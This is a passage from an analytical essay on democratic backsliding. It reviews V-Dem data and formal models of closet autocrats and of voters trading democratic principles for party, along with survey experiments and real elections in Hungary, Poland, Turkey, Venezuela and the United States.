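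The dispute is mostly about the world average, which can stay flat while some countries erode and others improve. Little and Meng (2024) wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to the replies, that everyone involved agreed that at least some countries were backsliding. Even *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a commentary that calls claims of global decline overstated, lists Hungary, India and Poland as backsliders and Venezuela as a case of democratic collapse.

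Expert bias could still distort the rates of recovery. Countries whose losses barely reached 0.10 points might not belong on the lists. If experts mark a country down under a leader they distrust and up again once that leader is gone, they would exaggerate both the erosion and the recovery. The clear cases are safer evidence than the percentages. In Hungary, for example, Somer and McCoy record a loss of 0.358 points between 2010 and 2024, and anyone can read the laws behind it.

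### The 2026 data and the United States

In V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Many countries lie close to the dividing line, so with measurement error the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Democracy was declining in 44 countries, which hold 41 percent of the world's people, and improving in 18. Twenty-eight of the declining countries were democracies when their decline began, and democracy had already broken down in 15 of those.

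The number of countries where democracy is declining has fallen from a record fifty in 2021, but a decline can end without being corrected. Eleven countries dropped off the list in the latest edition of the report. According to the report, four of them, including South Korea and Mauritius, have really improved. In five others the decline had merely stalled at a lower level, and the last two hover around the threshold for inclusion. Russia and Turkey left the list in earlier years because their governments had established stable autocracies.

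Ten countries were in the middle of a U-turn. Nine of them had started as democracies, and five of the nine (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) reversed course before their democracies broke down. Between 1900 and 2022, only five of 44 had done so. Countries may be correcting earlier than they used to, but there are only nine cases, all unfinished. Zambia shows the risk of counting such cases too soon. It became an autocracy in 2013 and a democracy again in 2022, after the opposition won an election. By 2025 the new government's restrictions had pushed it back just below the threshold for democracy, though the report still lists it as a U-turn.

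The report's best-known finding is that democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level. That figure weights countries by population, so India accounts for much of the fall. The report favors this weighting to describe how much democracy the average person enjoys. If every country counts equally, as in the studies of recovery, the average is back to its 1995 level and 10 percent below its 2012 peak. V-Dem's steering committee adds in its statement on the new data that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

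The United States had the largest fall of any country, according to the same statement. Its liberal democracy score dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year drop. Most of the loss came from weaker limits on the executive, weaker protection of individual liberties and less media freedom. The country's score on the electoral index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, and V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy.

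The American case also shows that these classifications are provisional. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg listed the United States as a democracy that had stopped a decline before breakdown, after Donald Trump's first term. A year later it was declining again. Somer and McCoy's method would exclude the new decline, because a fall of 0.18 in one year is more than twice their limit for gradual erosion. V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores still use the ratings of the 2024 election. The November 2026 midterms will first count in the next release.

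## Why is it hard to recognise erosion and agree to resist it?

Citizens can deter a ruler from breaking a democracy's rules only if enough of them act together. Mass refusal to follow orders can bring down a government, but someone who refuses alone risks their career and changes nothing. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, therefore modelled the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen will resist only if enough others seem likely to join in. If a ruler expects them all to resist, it is in the ruler's interest to respect the rules.

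To resist erosion together, citizens must agree on which principles are fundamental and on when someone has violated them, as Clayton (2022) explains in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*. According to earlier surveys that Clayton cites, Americans broadly share the main democratic principles, but supporters of the two parties disagree about when and where violations are happening. Agreement on the principles can also be incomplete. Kaftan and Gessler, in *Democracy I Like*, found that people's reactions to an attack on an institution in Germany and Poland depended partly on what they understood democracy to be. Someone who equates democracy with majority rule may see nothing wrong when a majority overrides a court.

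Citizens also have to guess what others have noticed. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models a ruler who falls only if enough people rebel. Each person privately sees some sign of how the government is performing, such as their own standard of living, so someone who has had a bad year cannot tell how many others have had one too.

A coup removes most of this doubt within hours. Soldiers occupy the television station and suspend the constitution, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Resistance may still fail because the soldiers are armed, but people know what is happening. Hungary's lower retirement age for judges, by contrast, looked like a routine adjustment, and many people had no reason to notice it. Citizens who did object could not assume that their neighbours would too, and there was no obvious day to start protesting.

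### Closet autocrats and ideologues

People may follow a reform closely and still not know its purpose. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model voters who oppose authoritarianism but cannot see the government's intentions. The government may be an ideologue who wants a large policy change and needs an institutional reform to carry it out, or a "closet autocrat" who wants both the same policy and the power that comes with the reform. Voters must decide whether to keep the government after seeing only the reform.

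Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, a review of such models, set out the payoffs in an earlier version. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, be the size of the reform. Either type of government will then move policy as far as the reform allows, also to ρ. Voters would like policy to be at β, and they lose the square of the distance between β and the policy they get. If the government is autocratic, they lose a further ρ². The opposition would leave policy at 0, which costs them β². If voters put the chance of a closet autocrat at α, they keep the government as long as

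(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

Voters therefore accept bigger reforms if they want more change themselves, or if they think autocrats are rare. Suppose, for example, that they want a modest change (β = 0.3) and see a 10 percent chance of an autocrat. They will accept a reform of up to about 0.55. In the outcome that matters most here, ideologues and autocrats both propose the largest reform voters will accept, so voters can't use the proposal to tell which type they face. If the government is an ideologue, voters lose about 0.06, less than the 0.09 they would have lost under the opposition. If it is an autocrat, they lose about 0.36 and regret their choice.

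These voters dislike autocracy and reason correctly, but some of them still re-elect an autocrat. They could protect themselves by accepting only reforms so small that an autocrat would no longer find it worthwhile to imitate an ideologue. But they would then also have to give up changes they want from an honest government, which is a real loss in countries whose courts do need reform.

*Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) applies the model to Poland. After communism, Poland hardly vetted its judges for past collaboration, because the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the laws that would have required it. When the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and began pushing judges into early retirement, its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, presented this as the removal of communist holdovers. When protesters interrupted President Andrzej Duda in 2018 with chants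 of "Constitution!", he replied that most people in the region felt threatened by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law.

An ideologue who wanted to settle accounts with communism and an autocrat who wanted obedient courts might both have set a retirement age of 65 for judges, an example Nalepa gave in a talk covered by The Stanford Daily's *'Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,' professor says* (2021). A judge who turned 65 in 2018 was 28 when martial law began in 1981, so the age limit was a crude but plausible way to remove people who had served under martial law.

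Nalepa's survey evidence shows that Poles could be strongly committed to the rule of law and still approve of Law and Justice, particularly if they saw the court reforms as overdue decommunisation. But some may have believed this justification because they already supported the party. Experiments separate these explanations better. Chiopris and Nalepa (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, ran one around the 2019 elections. Uncertainty about a reformer's intentions made citizens with less experience of democratic rule more willing to re-elect someone making sweeping changes. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg also report clear support for their model from a Polish survey experiment. Nalepa worked on all three studies, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

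### How quickly suspicion grows

One ambiguous reform reveals little, but several in a row might reveal more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that voters start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that their leader is a closet autocrat, and that an autocrat is twice as likely as an ideologue to take each step they observe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, each step doubles the odds that the leader is an autocrat, which start at 1 to 9. Over four steps, the voters' suspicion rises from 10 percent to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 percent.

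So voters don't conclude that the leader is probably an autocrat until the fourth step, when the first three are already in force. Four steps can happen quickly, as Fidesz showed in its first year. In the reply about AI, Davidson assumes that people will understand a gradual threat better once it is under way. Voters in this example do, but the leader gains power in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on how revealing each step is. If an autocrat is 100 times as likely as an ideologue to send tanks to parliament, sending them raises the suspicion that a leader is an autocrat from 10 to 92 percent. If the leader takes only steps that an autocrat is 1.2 times as likely to take as an ideologue, suspicion passes 50 percent at the thirteenth step. If both types act identically, suspicion stays at 10 percent however many steps the leader takes.

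Recognising erosion also depends on what people believe at the start. The Polish experiment in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?* (2026) found that supporters of both government and opposition parties thought changes to checks and balances were well meant if their own party proposed them and malicious if a rival did. The table applies the doubling rule to three groups of voters.

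| Starting suspicion | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Passes one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (loyal supporters) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | step 7 |
| 10 percent | 18 | 31 | 47 | 64 | step 4 |
| 30 percent (opponents) | 46 | 63 | 77 | 87 | step 2 |

After two steps, opponents think the leader is more likely than not to be an autocrat, while loyal supporters put the chance at 4 percent. Both groups have seen the same events and revised their beliefs correctly. But opponents who want to protest at this point cannot expect supporters to join them, so the coordination problem remains even though everyone is learning.

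The calculation treats each step as separate evidence, which makes voters slower to recognise erosion than they need to be. As Scheppele argued about Hungary, the steps can reveal much more together than separately. An honest reformer might have good reason to enlarge a court, or to change how parliament nominates its judges, but would less often need to do both while also cutting the court's powers. People who hear about these reforms one at a time, months apart, may never notice the combination, because they would have to remember the earlier reforms and see how they fit together.

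### Warnings from people who stand to gain

Opposition politicians can warn voters about democratic erosion, but they may also gain from false alarms. In a 2021 model by the political scientist Michael Miller, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, citizens cannot see whether the government is trying to subvert democracy. The opposition gets an imperfect signal of whether it is, and can call on citizens to mobilise. Because the opposition takes office if citizens overthrow the government, it has a reason to raise the alarm even when it has seen nothing wrong.

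Citizens who know this discount the warnings. An alarm that the opposition would raise in any case has a ratio of one in the earlier arithmetic, so it should not change anyone's mind. In Miller's model, the problem is worst when the government is very likely to win the next election. An opposition with little hope at the polls calls for mobilisation too often, and the government responds with frequent power grabs. (A government with very little chance of winning also tends to subvert democracy, because it has no other way to stay in office.) If citizens become more willing to mobilise for democracy, the problem can even get worse, because the opposition then gains more from false alarms.

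Real oppositions have reputations to protect, and many people trust a court or a newspaper that has nothing to gain from a change of government. Clayton notes that in Miller's work, citizens can detect misleading politicians only when outside sources, such as the media, are highly reliable. In Hungary, Fidesz later weakened those sources too.

### What survey respondents recognise

Experiments can test how well people recognise a threat when they hear about it. In August 2022 Clayton surveyed 2,914 American Democrats and Republicans. One group read about a groundwork action, a modest change that makes a later seizure of power possible. The action was a law, modelled on an Arizona bill, that let another state's legislature review the counting of ballots and accept or reject election results. A second group read about the same law and also read that the party that passed it later lost an election,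 alleged fraud on very little evidence, rejected the result and called a new vote. A control group read about a harmless measure. Clayton randomly varied which party was responsible.

That autumn, 2,694 other people read about the groundwork law, either with no justification or with one from a sponsor of the law. The sponsor claimed that the law would strengthen democracy, either by preventing fraud or by protecting voting rights.

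| What respondents read | Called it a threat to democracy | Supported it |
|---|---|---|
| August: harmless measure | 44 percent | 58 percent |
| August: groundwork law | 65 percent | 45 percent |
| August: law and power grab | 75 percent | about a third |
| Autumn: groundwork law, no justification | 68 percent | 34 percent |
| Autumn: law justified as preventing fraud | 53 percent | 49 percent |
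| Autumn: law justified as protecting voting rights | 55 percent | 43 percent |

Most people saw the groundwork law as a threat before anyone had abused it. The gap between the harmless measure and the law was 21 points, and reading about the power grab added only another 10. People recognised the threat more readily than the closet-autocrat model might suggest, but the survey made this fairly easy by stating in two sentences that politicians could reject an election. The threat is much less obvious in a rule about who sits on a nominating committee.

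Justifications cut the share of respondents who saw a threat by 13 to 15 points. They had the most effect when they came from a respondent's own party. When their own party justified the law, 55 to 73 percent of partisans supported it. Only 33 percent of Republicans saw a threat when Republicans defended the law as protecting voting rights, compared with 62 percent when Democrats defended it in the same words. A college degree made almost no difference. Some respondents may also have recognised a threat but accepted it for their party's sake.

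The levels of support are less reliable than the differences within each survey. People read the same groundwork text in both surveys, but 45 percent supported the law in August and only 34 percent in the autumn. Clayton also tested only one kind of law, left out independents and presented each measure in isolation, whereas another experiment has varied the order in which people encounter violations. Respondents also heard no arguments against the justification, whereas in real life an opposition would make them.

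Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested whether a party's justifications increase support for a bill that gives a state official more power to intervene in elections. In the days before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a mock news story about such a bill. The story quoted critics from the other party and from a non-partisan organisation. The party behind the bill either declined to comment, claimed a mandate from the voters or said that its rivals threatened democracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, neither justification raised support by more than 0.01, while support was 0.10 higher when the bill came from the respondent's own party.

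In Poland, 2,000 people read about a party taking control of public broadcasting, and those who could not recall who had done what had to reread the story. The own-party effect was 0.20. The justifications added 0.06 to 0.08 among people who liked the party and nothing among those who disliked it.

Bor and Mazepus conclude that leaders cannot easily disguise an attack on democracy as a defence of it. Their study is good evidence that justifications work less well when opponents can answer them, but I doubt it overturns Clayton's result. Respondents in the American survey were all asked about a bill "passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even the group that read no comment from the party had already seen the justification that won the most support in Clayton's study. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a second justification.

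Attention was also poor. Only 56 percent of the Americans could say which party had passed the bill they had just read about, and 59 percent could identify the reason its spokesperson gave. People this inattentive are as hard to warn as they are to mislead with clever arguments.

### Divided oppositions

Even politicians and activists, who follow events closely, disagree. Somer and McCoy call the problem regime uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a government threatens democracy or is only pursuing policies its opponents dislike. They divide the defenders of democracy into three groups. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and want to rely on ordinary opposition in parliament and the courts. Alarmists see an imminent danger and favour exceptional measures, from impeachment to a general strike. Strategic alarmists also see the danger, but prefer to work through normal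 politics as far as possible because they doubt the public would support more drastic measures.

All three groups took part in Turkey's 2010 referendum on 26 constitutional amendments. Many supporters of democracy were cautioners. They assessed each amendment separately, decided that the good ones outweighed the changes to the judiciary, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists saw the judicial changes as part of a pattern that included partisan appointments and divisive speeches, and some called for a boycott or a general strike. Strategic alarmists shared these suspicions but voted yes because they feared that a no vote would alienate the government's supporters and bring out the government's authoritarian tendencies.

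The alarmists turned out to be right about the courts. But they based part of their case on the governing party's background in political Islam, which was unlikely to persuade religious voters who had felt excluded by the old secular establishment. Most of the public was also content with the government's performance, so the strategic alarmists had reason to think that louder warnings would reduce support for the opposition. Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing on a reading of the threat may matter even more than having the correct one. This fits Weingast's argument that a limit deters a ruler only if enough people will defend the same one.

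A shocking event can produce agreement to resist. In March 2025, the Trump administration was closing agencies and refusing to spend money that Congress had approved. Democrats in Congress were divided over whether to force a government shutdown in response. Their Senate leader helped Republicans avoid one, which angered many Democrats. In January 2026, after immigration agents killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats quickly united behind the threat of a partial shutdown.

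Venezuela's opposition took much longer. In 1999 its parties treated the election of Chávez's constituent assembly as an ordinary contest and put up competing candidates, who lost badly to his coordinated list. In 2002 and 2003 opposition groups went to the other extreme and tried to remove Chávez through a military coup, a general strike and mass protests, all of which failed. The coup also damaged their claim to be defending democracy.

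They then found that an alarm can discourage the people it is supposed to rouse. After the opposition denounced the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent, it struggled to persuade its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. It boycotted the legislative elections of 2005, which left Chávez's party in full control of the legislature and helped it take over the supreme court. (Turkish opposition leaders have drawn the opposite lesson. They tell voters that elections are winnable and complain only in private about how unfair they have become. This may have slowed the erosion, but it has not stopped it.)

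For the next decade Venezuela's opposition remained split over whether to contest elections or boycott them. By 2015 the threat was obvious enough for the parties to agree on joint candidates. That unity won them a supermajority in the legislature, but by then the government controlled the supreme court and could use it to block them.

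## Do voters give up democratic principles for their party and its policies?

Elections remove part of the coordination problem, because voting against a leader in secret carries almost no risk, whatever other people do. Venezuelans, Turks and Hungarians nevertheless re-elected leaders whom opponents and foreign observers openly accused of dismantling democracy. Some of those voters may have missed the danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik suggests that many others saw and disliked it, but thought a victory for the other side would be worse.

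### How much manipulation a voter will accept

Svolik (2017), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, models an election between an incumbent who can manipulate the result and a challenger who cannot. Let x be the policy a voter likes best, a the incumbent's policy and b the challenger's. Voters lose the square of the distance between x and the winner's policy. Let μ be the lead in vote share that the incumbent gains through manipulation, and γ how strongly voters dislike it. If a manipulating incumbent wins, every voter loses a further γμ², including the incumbent's own supporters. A voter therefore backs the incumbent as long as

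(x − b)² − (x − a)² > γμ².

The left side is what the voter gains from the incumbent's policies, and the right side is what the manipulation costs.

Suppose that on a policy scale from −0.5 to 0.5 the incumbent stands at 0.25 and the challenger at −0.25, and that γ is 2. A firm supporter at 0.3 would lose about 0.30 under the challenger and almost nothing under the incumbent. If manipulation gives the incumbent a lead of 20 points, this supporter loses 2 × 0.2², or 0.08, which is far too little to change the vote. The supporter would tolerate a lead of nearly 39 points. A moderate at 0.05 gains only 0.05 from the incumbent's policies, less than the 0.08 lost to manipulation, and so switches to the challenger.

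In this example the incumbent loses only the voters between 0 and 0.08. They make up 8 percent of an evenly spread electorate, and the incumbent wins what would have been a tied election by 52 percent to 48. If half of all voters sit at the two extremes instead, only 4 percent switch and the incumbent wins by 56 to 44. The amount of manipulation that gives the incumbent the best chance of winning also doubles, from a lead of 12.5 points to one of 25. Moving the two parties' policies further apart has a similar effect, because supporters then have more to lose from a change of government.

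In the closet-autocrat model, voters re-elect an autocrat because they cannot see the leader's intentions, whereas voters in Svolik's model know what the incumbent is doing, so warning them would achieve nothing. If real voters behave like Svolik's, their behavior is strong evidence against the reply that a gradual loss leaves time to correct it. They value what they are losing, see that they are losing it, and could safely stop the loss at the next election, but too few of them vote to do so.

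Svolik tested for this behaviour in Venezuela in the autumn of 2016. Respondents in a nationally representative survey chose between two invented candidates with different economic policies and different plans for the country's partisan electoral commission and supreme court. A candidate who wanted to keep these bodies partisan rather than make them impartial lost the support of moderates spanning up to half of the ideological distance between Hugo Chávez and the opposition leader Henrique Capriles. But Venezuela had so few moderates that the candidate's vote fell by only about 20 percent. The moderates who defected had less to lose by switching than the partisans who stayed, but they did not seem to support democracy more or understand it better.

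### What an undemocratic position costs an American candidate

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, ran a more detailed experiment. In August and September 2018, they showed 1,691 Americans sixteen pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and asked them to choose one from each pair. They randomly varied the candidates' age, gender, race, job, experience, party and positions on one economic and one social policy. In seven of the sixteen pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The other candidate's description had a neutral item instead, such as having served on a committee that scheduled the legislature's sessions. The descriptions avoided loaded terms like "gerrymandering". One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents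 had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic.

Undemocratic candidates won 38.3 percent of the vote instead of the 50 percent they would otherwise have won. The size of this loss depended heavily on what else voters had to consider.

| Contests or voters compared | Vote share lost by the undemocratic candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 |
| Both candidates offer the same policies, or their differences cancel out | 15.9 |
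| Both candidates belong to the same party | 13.3 |
| The candidates belong to different parties | 10.4 |
| Voters who are about equally close to both candidates on policy | 12.9 |
| Voters who are much closer to one candidate on policy | 3.0 |
| Contests most like real elections | 3.5 |

The estimate of 3.0 is imprecise, and the true figure could be zero or as high as 11. The last row covers contests between a Democrat and a Republican in which the Republican was further right on both policies. Random assignment produced many unusual candidates, such as Republicans with left-wing tax plans, who gave voters reasons to cross party lines. In these more realistic contests, most voters preferred the same candidate on both party and policy, and they were less willing to give up both.

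A loss of 3.5 points can still decide a close race. Each voter who switches also adds a vote for the rival, so the margin changes by about 7 points. But few American politicians face close races. Graham and Svolik calculate that the winning margin was small enough for the penalty to matter in 5.1 percent of House of Representatives districts in 2016 and 15.2 percent in 2018.

When neither candidate took an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose the one from their own party. This fell to 54.8 percent when their own party's candidate took such a position, so only about 13 percent of those who would have voted for their party's candidate defected. Independents who leaned towards a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat its undemocratic candidate, but most strong partisans did not defect.

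Voters punished such candidates more when both candidates belonged to the same party, as in a primary, where voters can reject one without helping the other party. But in most states, supporters of the rival party, who punished these candidates most, cannot vote in that primary.

Respondents also punished some violations of democratic principles more than others. Candidates lost 16.1 points for wanting to prosecute journalists and 14.1 for wanting to ignore court rulings, but only about 10.5 for supporting a gerrymander that would win their party two extra seats, or for suggesting that the governor rule by executive order. The gerrymander and rule by executive order are closest to the quiet changes that elected leaders made in Hungary. Respondents punished a conviction for underpaying taxes, or reports of several extramarital affairs, more severely than any violation of democratic principles.

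### Do voters know that they are making a trade?

People who vote for an undemocratic candidate may not think they are giving anything up. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) argues that they adjust their idea of what is democratic to fit the policies they want. In late 2020, about 3,300 Americans read short descriptions of an unnamed senator's actions or proposals. In one version, for example, the senator proposed to reduce immigration. In another, the senator also wanted to ban vocal pro-immigration activists from protesting in public spaces. Other respondents read matching versions with the politics reversed.

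Sixty-two percent of left-wing respondents considered undemocratic behaviour from the right highly undemocratic, but only 36 percent did when the same behaviour served a left-wing cause. Among right-wing respondents, 51 percent considered such behaviour highly undemocratic when it came from the left, and 27 percent when it came from the right. Krishnarajan estimates that about two-thirds of respondents saw undemocratic behaviour on their own side as at least as democratic as ordinary politics on the other side.

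Respondents might have called the senator's behaviour undemocratic just to express dislike, so Krishnarajan first let them say whether they approved of it. The survey also asked how the behaviour affected the aspect of democracy they had earlier named as most important, such as free elections or a free press. The bias persisted. When respondents explained their answers, those who showed the bias wrote more about immigration, taxes and the good of the country, while the others wrote more about speech, protest and voting.

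The partisan gap was larger for blatant proposals, such as barring all business leaders or all union leaders from running for Congress, than for smaller violations, such as keeping hostile journalists out of a press conference. This makes it less likely that the public will unite against a leader who finally goes too far. Krishnarajan found broadly similar biases in a survey of more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, although results in Israel were inconsistent. People rationalised extensively in countries with recent erosion and less in old, stable democracies.

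If Krishnarajan is right, voters are less calculating than Svolik's model assumes. Graham and Svolik's results hardly changed when they used each respondent's own rating of how undemocratic a practice was, but respondents had given those ratings before seeing the practice attached to a candidate they might want to elect. In a more direct test, the experimenters in *Party over Democracy?* told a demographically representative sample of American partisans that their own politician had violated a democratic principle. They explained, for instance, that a ban on opponents' public gatherings violated freedom of assembly. Support for the politician fell only slightly. Some respondents may have rejected the explanation, but the result suggests that others knowingly put their party first.

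### Different ideas of democracy

Voters and researchers may also disagree about what counts as a violation. In *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025) studied how people's ideas of democracy shape their choice of candidate. Dolan (2025) writes in a news report on the research, *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, that differences in these ideas affect whether voters recognise violations or excuse them, and that some voters are willing to overlook attacks on minority rights. These voters may sincerely believe that democracy does not require protecting minority rights, in which case they are not giving up a democratic principle they value.

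Kaftan and Gessler's experiment in Germany and Poland also supports this explanation. Earlier studies reviewed in *Democracy I Like* found that people with a majoritarian idea of democracy were more tolerant of undemocratic acts, as were people with populist or authoritarian attitudes.

Sincere disagreement cannot explain everything, however, because a person who honestly believes in majority rule should accept it from either party. *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022) found that Americans were more supportive of policies that erode democratic norms when their own party was in power. The difference was larger among strong partisans and among people who felt threatened by the other party. Krishnarajan also found the bias among people with each of the main ideas of democracy, even when the senator violated the aspect they had named as most important.

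In *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*, Petrova (2026) reports on a study that found Americans often judge rule-bending by which party gains from it. Apparent differences in how much Democrats and Republicans value democracy depended heavily on the issue. In Britain, Tilley, Bejan and Hobolt (2026) found in *Partisan (In)Tolerance and Affective Polarization* that people were much more willing to interfere with contentious activities by the other party's supporters than with the same activities by their own. This gap was larger among people who were more hostile towards the other party, but it had no clear relationship with how tolerant people said they were in the abstract. Surveys that ask whether people believe in democracy or free speech are therefore a poor guide to what they will do when their party has something to gain.

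### Are partisans more forgiving, or just more loyal?

Partisanship could protect an undemocratic candidate even if partisans minded the violation as much as anyone else, because they might favour the candidate so strongly to begin with that the usual loss of support wouldn't change their vote. *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians* (Frederiksen, 2023), a summary of several studies, finds that this is mostly what happens.

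In the autumn of 2020, about 14,000 people in the United States, Britain, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea assessed invented candidates for president or prime minister. Some candidates supported closing polling stations in areas that favoured their opponents, or said it was acceptable to harass journalists who would not reveal their sources. These candidates lost about as much support among people who liked their party as among people who disliked it. If anything, people who agreed with a candidate's policies punished the violation slightly more. But candidates still gained support from sharing a respondent's party and policies, and from a reputation for competence, so respondents could still prefer an undemocratic candidate from their own side to a democratic one from the other.

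Frederiksen concludes that partisanship does not make voters tolerate undemocratic behaviour, whereas Graham and Svolik concluded that most Americans are partisans first and democrats second. They disagree partly because they emphasise different measures of lost support. In Graham and Svolik's data, undemocratic candidates lost 8.3 points among voters from their own party and 12.6 points among voters from the other, a fairly modest difference. But candidates have far fewer supporters to lose in the other party, so they lost 34 percent of the support they would otherwise have had there, compared with 13 percent in their own party. I think both results are compatible with Svolik's main argument, which requires only that supporters' reasons for staying with a candidate outweigh their objection to undemocratic behaviour.

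Frederiksen's experiment measured voting intentions, not whether respondents thought a candidate had violated democracy, so it cannot show how many of the people who stayed loyal had rationalised the behaviour. A vote for such a candidate also does not prove approval of the violation. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?* likewise argues that researchers should not equate vote choice with support for changing democratic institutions. Jacob (2024), in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, separated the two in an experiment in Poland. Many people opposed undemocratic conduct by politicians, but most of them were unwilling to reconsider their vote because of it, so their disapproval had little effect on politicians' electoral prospects.

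Voters may stay loyal to an undemocratic candidate because they dislike the alternative, so Frederiksen tested whether a more acceptable alternative would change their choice. In a 2022 study of 2,100 people in England, some could choose only between Labour and the Conservatives, while others could also choose the Liberal Democrats, a party between them. Supporters of the two main parties were no more likely to abandon an undemocratic candidate when they had the third option. Those who did leave tended to move to the Liberal Democrats instead of the main rival, which could split the opposition vote in a system where the party with the most votes wins the seat. In ten countries, Frederiksen also warned people that democracy was vulnerable and at risk of breaking down, but this had very little effect on how severely they punished undemocratic candidates.

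### What voters have done in real elections

These experiments ask people about invented politicians, which could distort the results in either direction. Respondents may exaggerate their principles because their answers have no consequences for them. They may also punish a violation less when it is one line in a list than when it leads the news for weeks. Frederiksen notes that such experiments are poorly suited to studying leaders like Erdoğan or Trump, to whom many voters have a strong personal attachment, and that they leave out the justifications real leaders give. Nearly all the experiments also ask for a single choice, whereas voters in an eroding democracy face a leader with a long record.

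Graham and Svolik had an unusual chance to study actual votes in Montana's May 2017 special election for the House of Representatives. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from *The Guardian* who had asked about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements of him the next morning. Most voters used absentee ballots, and election officials had received more than 90 percent of these before the assault, so only people who voted on election day could react to it.

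The researchers compared how each group's Republican vote had changed since November 2016, using 87 precincts in five counties that counted the two kinds of ballot separately. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups. The assault cost Gianforte an estimated 3.6 points among election-day voters. The loss was largest in politically moderate precincts and faded in strongly Republican ones. He won 50 percent to 44, and Montanans elected him governor in 2020.

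The penalty happens to match the 3.5 points in the more realistic survey contests, but an assault is a poor measure of how voters respond to democratic erosion, because some will have punished Gianforte's temper rather than his attitude to a free press. Precinct totals also cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

Frederiksen studied a wider range of real violations by comparing governments' approval ratings over time in 43 countries. When V-Dem's experts recorded more undemocratic behaviour by a government, its support fell sharply in young democracies but not in older ones. Frederiksen suggests that people in older democracies may remember autocracy less clearly, have stronger ties to parties and trust the political elite to prevent a breakdown. If so, voters become a weaker check as a democracy ages. The comparison provides little evidence about the most established democracies,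 such as Denmark, because they have had too few violations to study.

American voters did seem to punish some candidates who denied that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. In the 2022 midterms, such candidates lost the races for secretary of state, the office that usually oversees elections, in Arizona, Michigan and Nevada. In Nevada, the Republican candidate for governor won with a vote share about two points higher than that of the party's candidate for secretary of state. However, election deniers won the same office in Indiana and Wyoming, where Republicans could lose a few points and still win, as Graham and Svolik would expect. Some of the losing candidates were also inexperienced or held extreme views on other issues, so their shortfall does not measure the penalty for denial alone. Two years later Trump, who had tried to overturn the 2020 result, won the presidency and the popular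 vote.

Istanbul in 2019 is a clearer example of punishment. The opposition's Ekrem İmamoğlu won the mayoral election in March by fewer than 14,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result after Erdoğan's party appealed, and İmamoğlu won the rerun in June by about 800,000. Yet the governing party's candidate lost only about 220,000 votes between the two elections, or roughly 5 percent of his March total. İmamoğlu gained more votes from people who had supported smaller parties or had not cast a valid vote in March than from the governing party's supporters. Because the city was so evenly divided, even a small loss for the governing party mattered. Erdoğan won another presidential term in 2023.

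In Poland, Law and Justice raised its share of the vote from 38 percent in 2015 to 44 percent in 2019, after four years of conflict over the courts. Its ally, President Duda, narrowly won re-election in 2020. In 2023 the party's share fell to 35 percent and it lost its majority. *No Need for Revenge*, by Frederiksen, Willer and Petersen, describes the result as a shock victory for a pro-democratic alliance after eight years of backsliding. But turnout rose from 62 to 74 percent, and Law and Justice received only about 5 percent fewer votes than in 2019. It lost power mainly because many more people voted for its opponents, not because large numbers of its supporters abandoned it.

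## Can prosperity, patronage and security buy consent?

Some people keep voting for a leader who weakens democracy even though they have no strong loyalty to the leader or the party. They may credit the government with a growing economy, depend on a job or subsidy that officials could take away if they seemed disloyal, or fear that a change of government would leave them poorer or less safe. All of them may know about the erosion and dislike it. But voters whose wages depend on the mayor are less free to act on that than voters who simply approve of the government's results, because they could lose their income if they withdrew their support.

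### Credit for good results

Support for governments that erode democracy has often risen and fallen with the economy. Turkey grew by about 7 percent a year between 2003 and 2007, and the governing party's vote share rose from 34 to 47 percent. It fell below 40 percent in the local elections of March 2009, during a recession, and reached almost 50 percent in 2011 after a strong recovery. In Poland, Law and Justice introduced a generous child benefit in 2016 and extended it to every child a few months before the 2019 election, during a boom. But growth also helps governing parties in healthy democracies, so these cases don't show that it makes voters more tolerant of erosion.

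Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, used a five-country experiment with invented candidates and found that competence did not reduce the support candidates lost for undemocratic behaviour.

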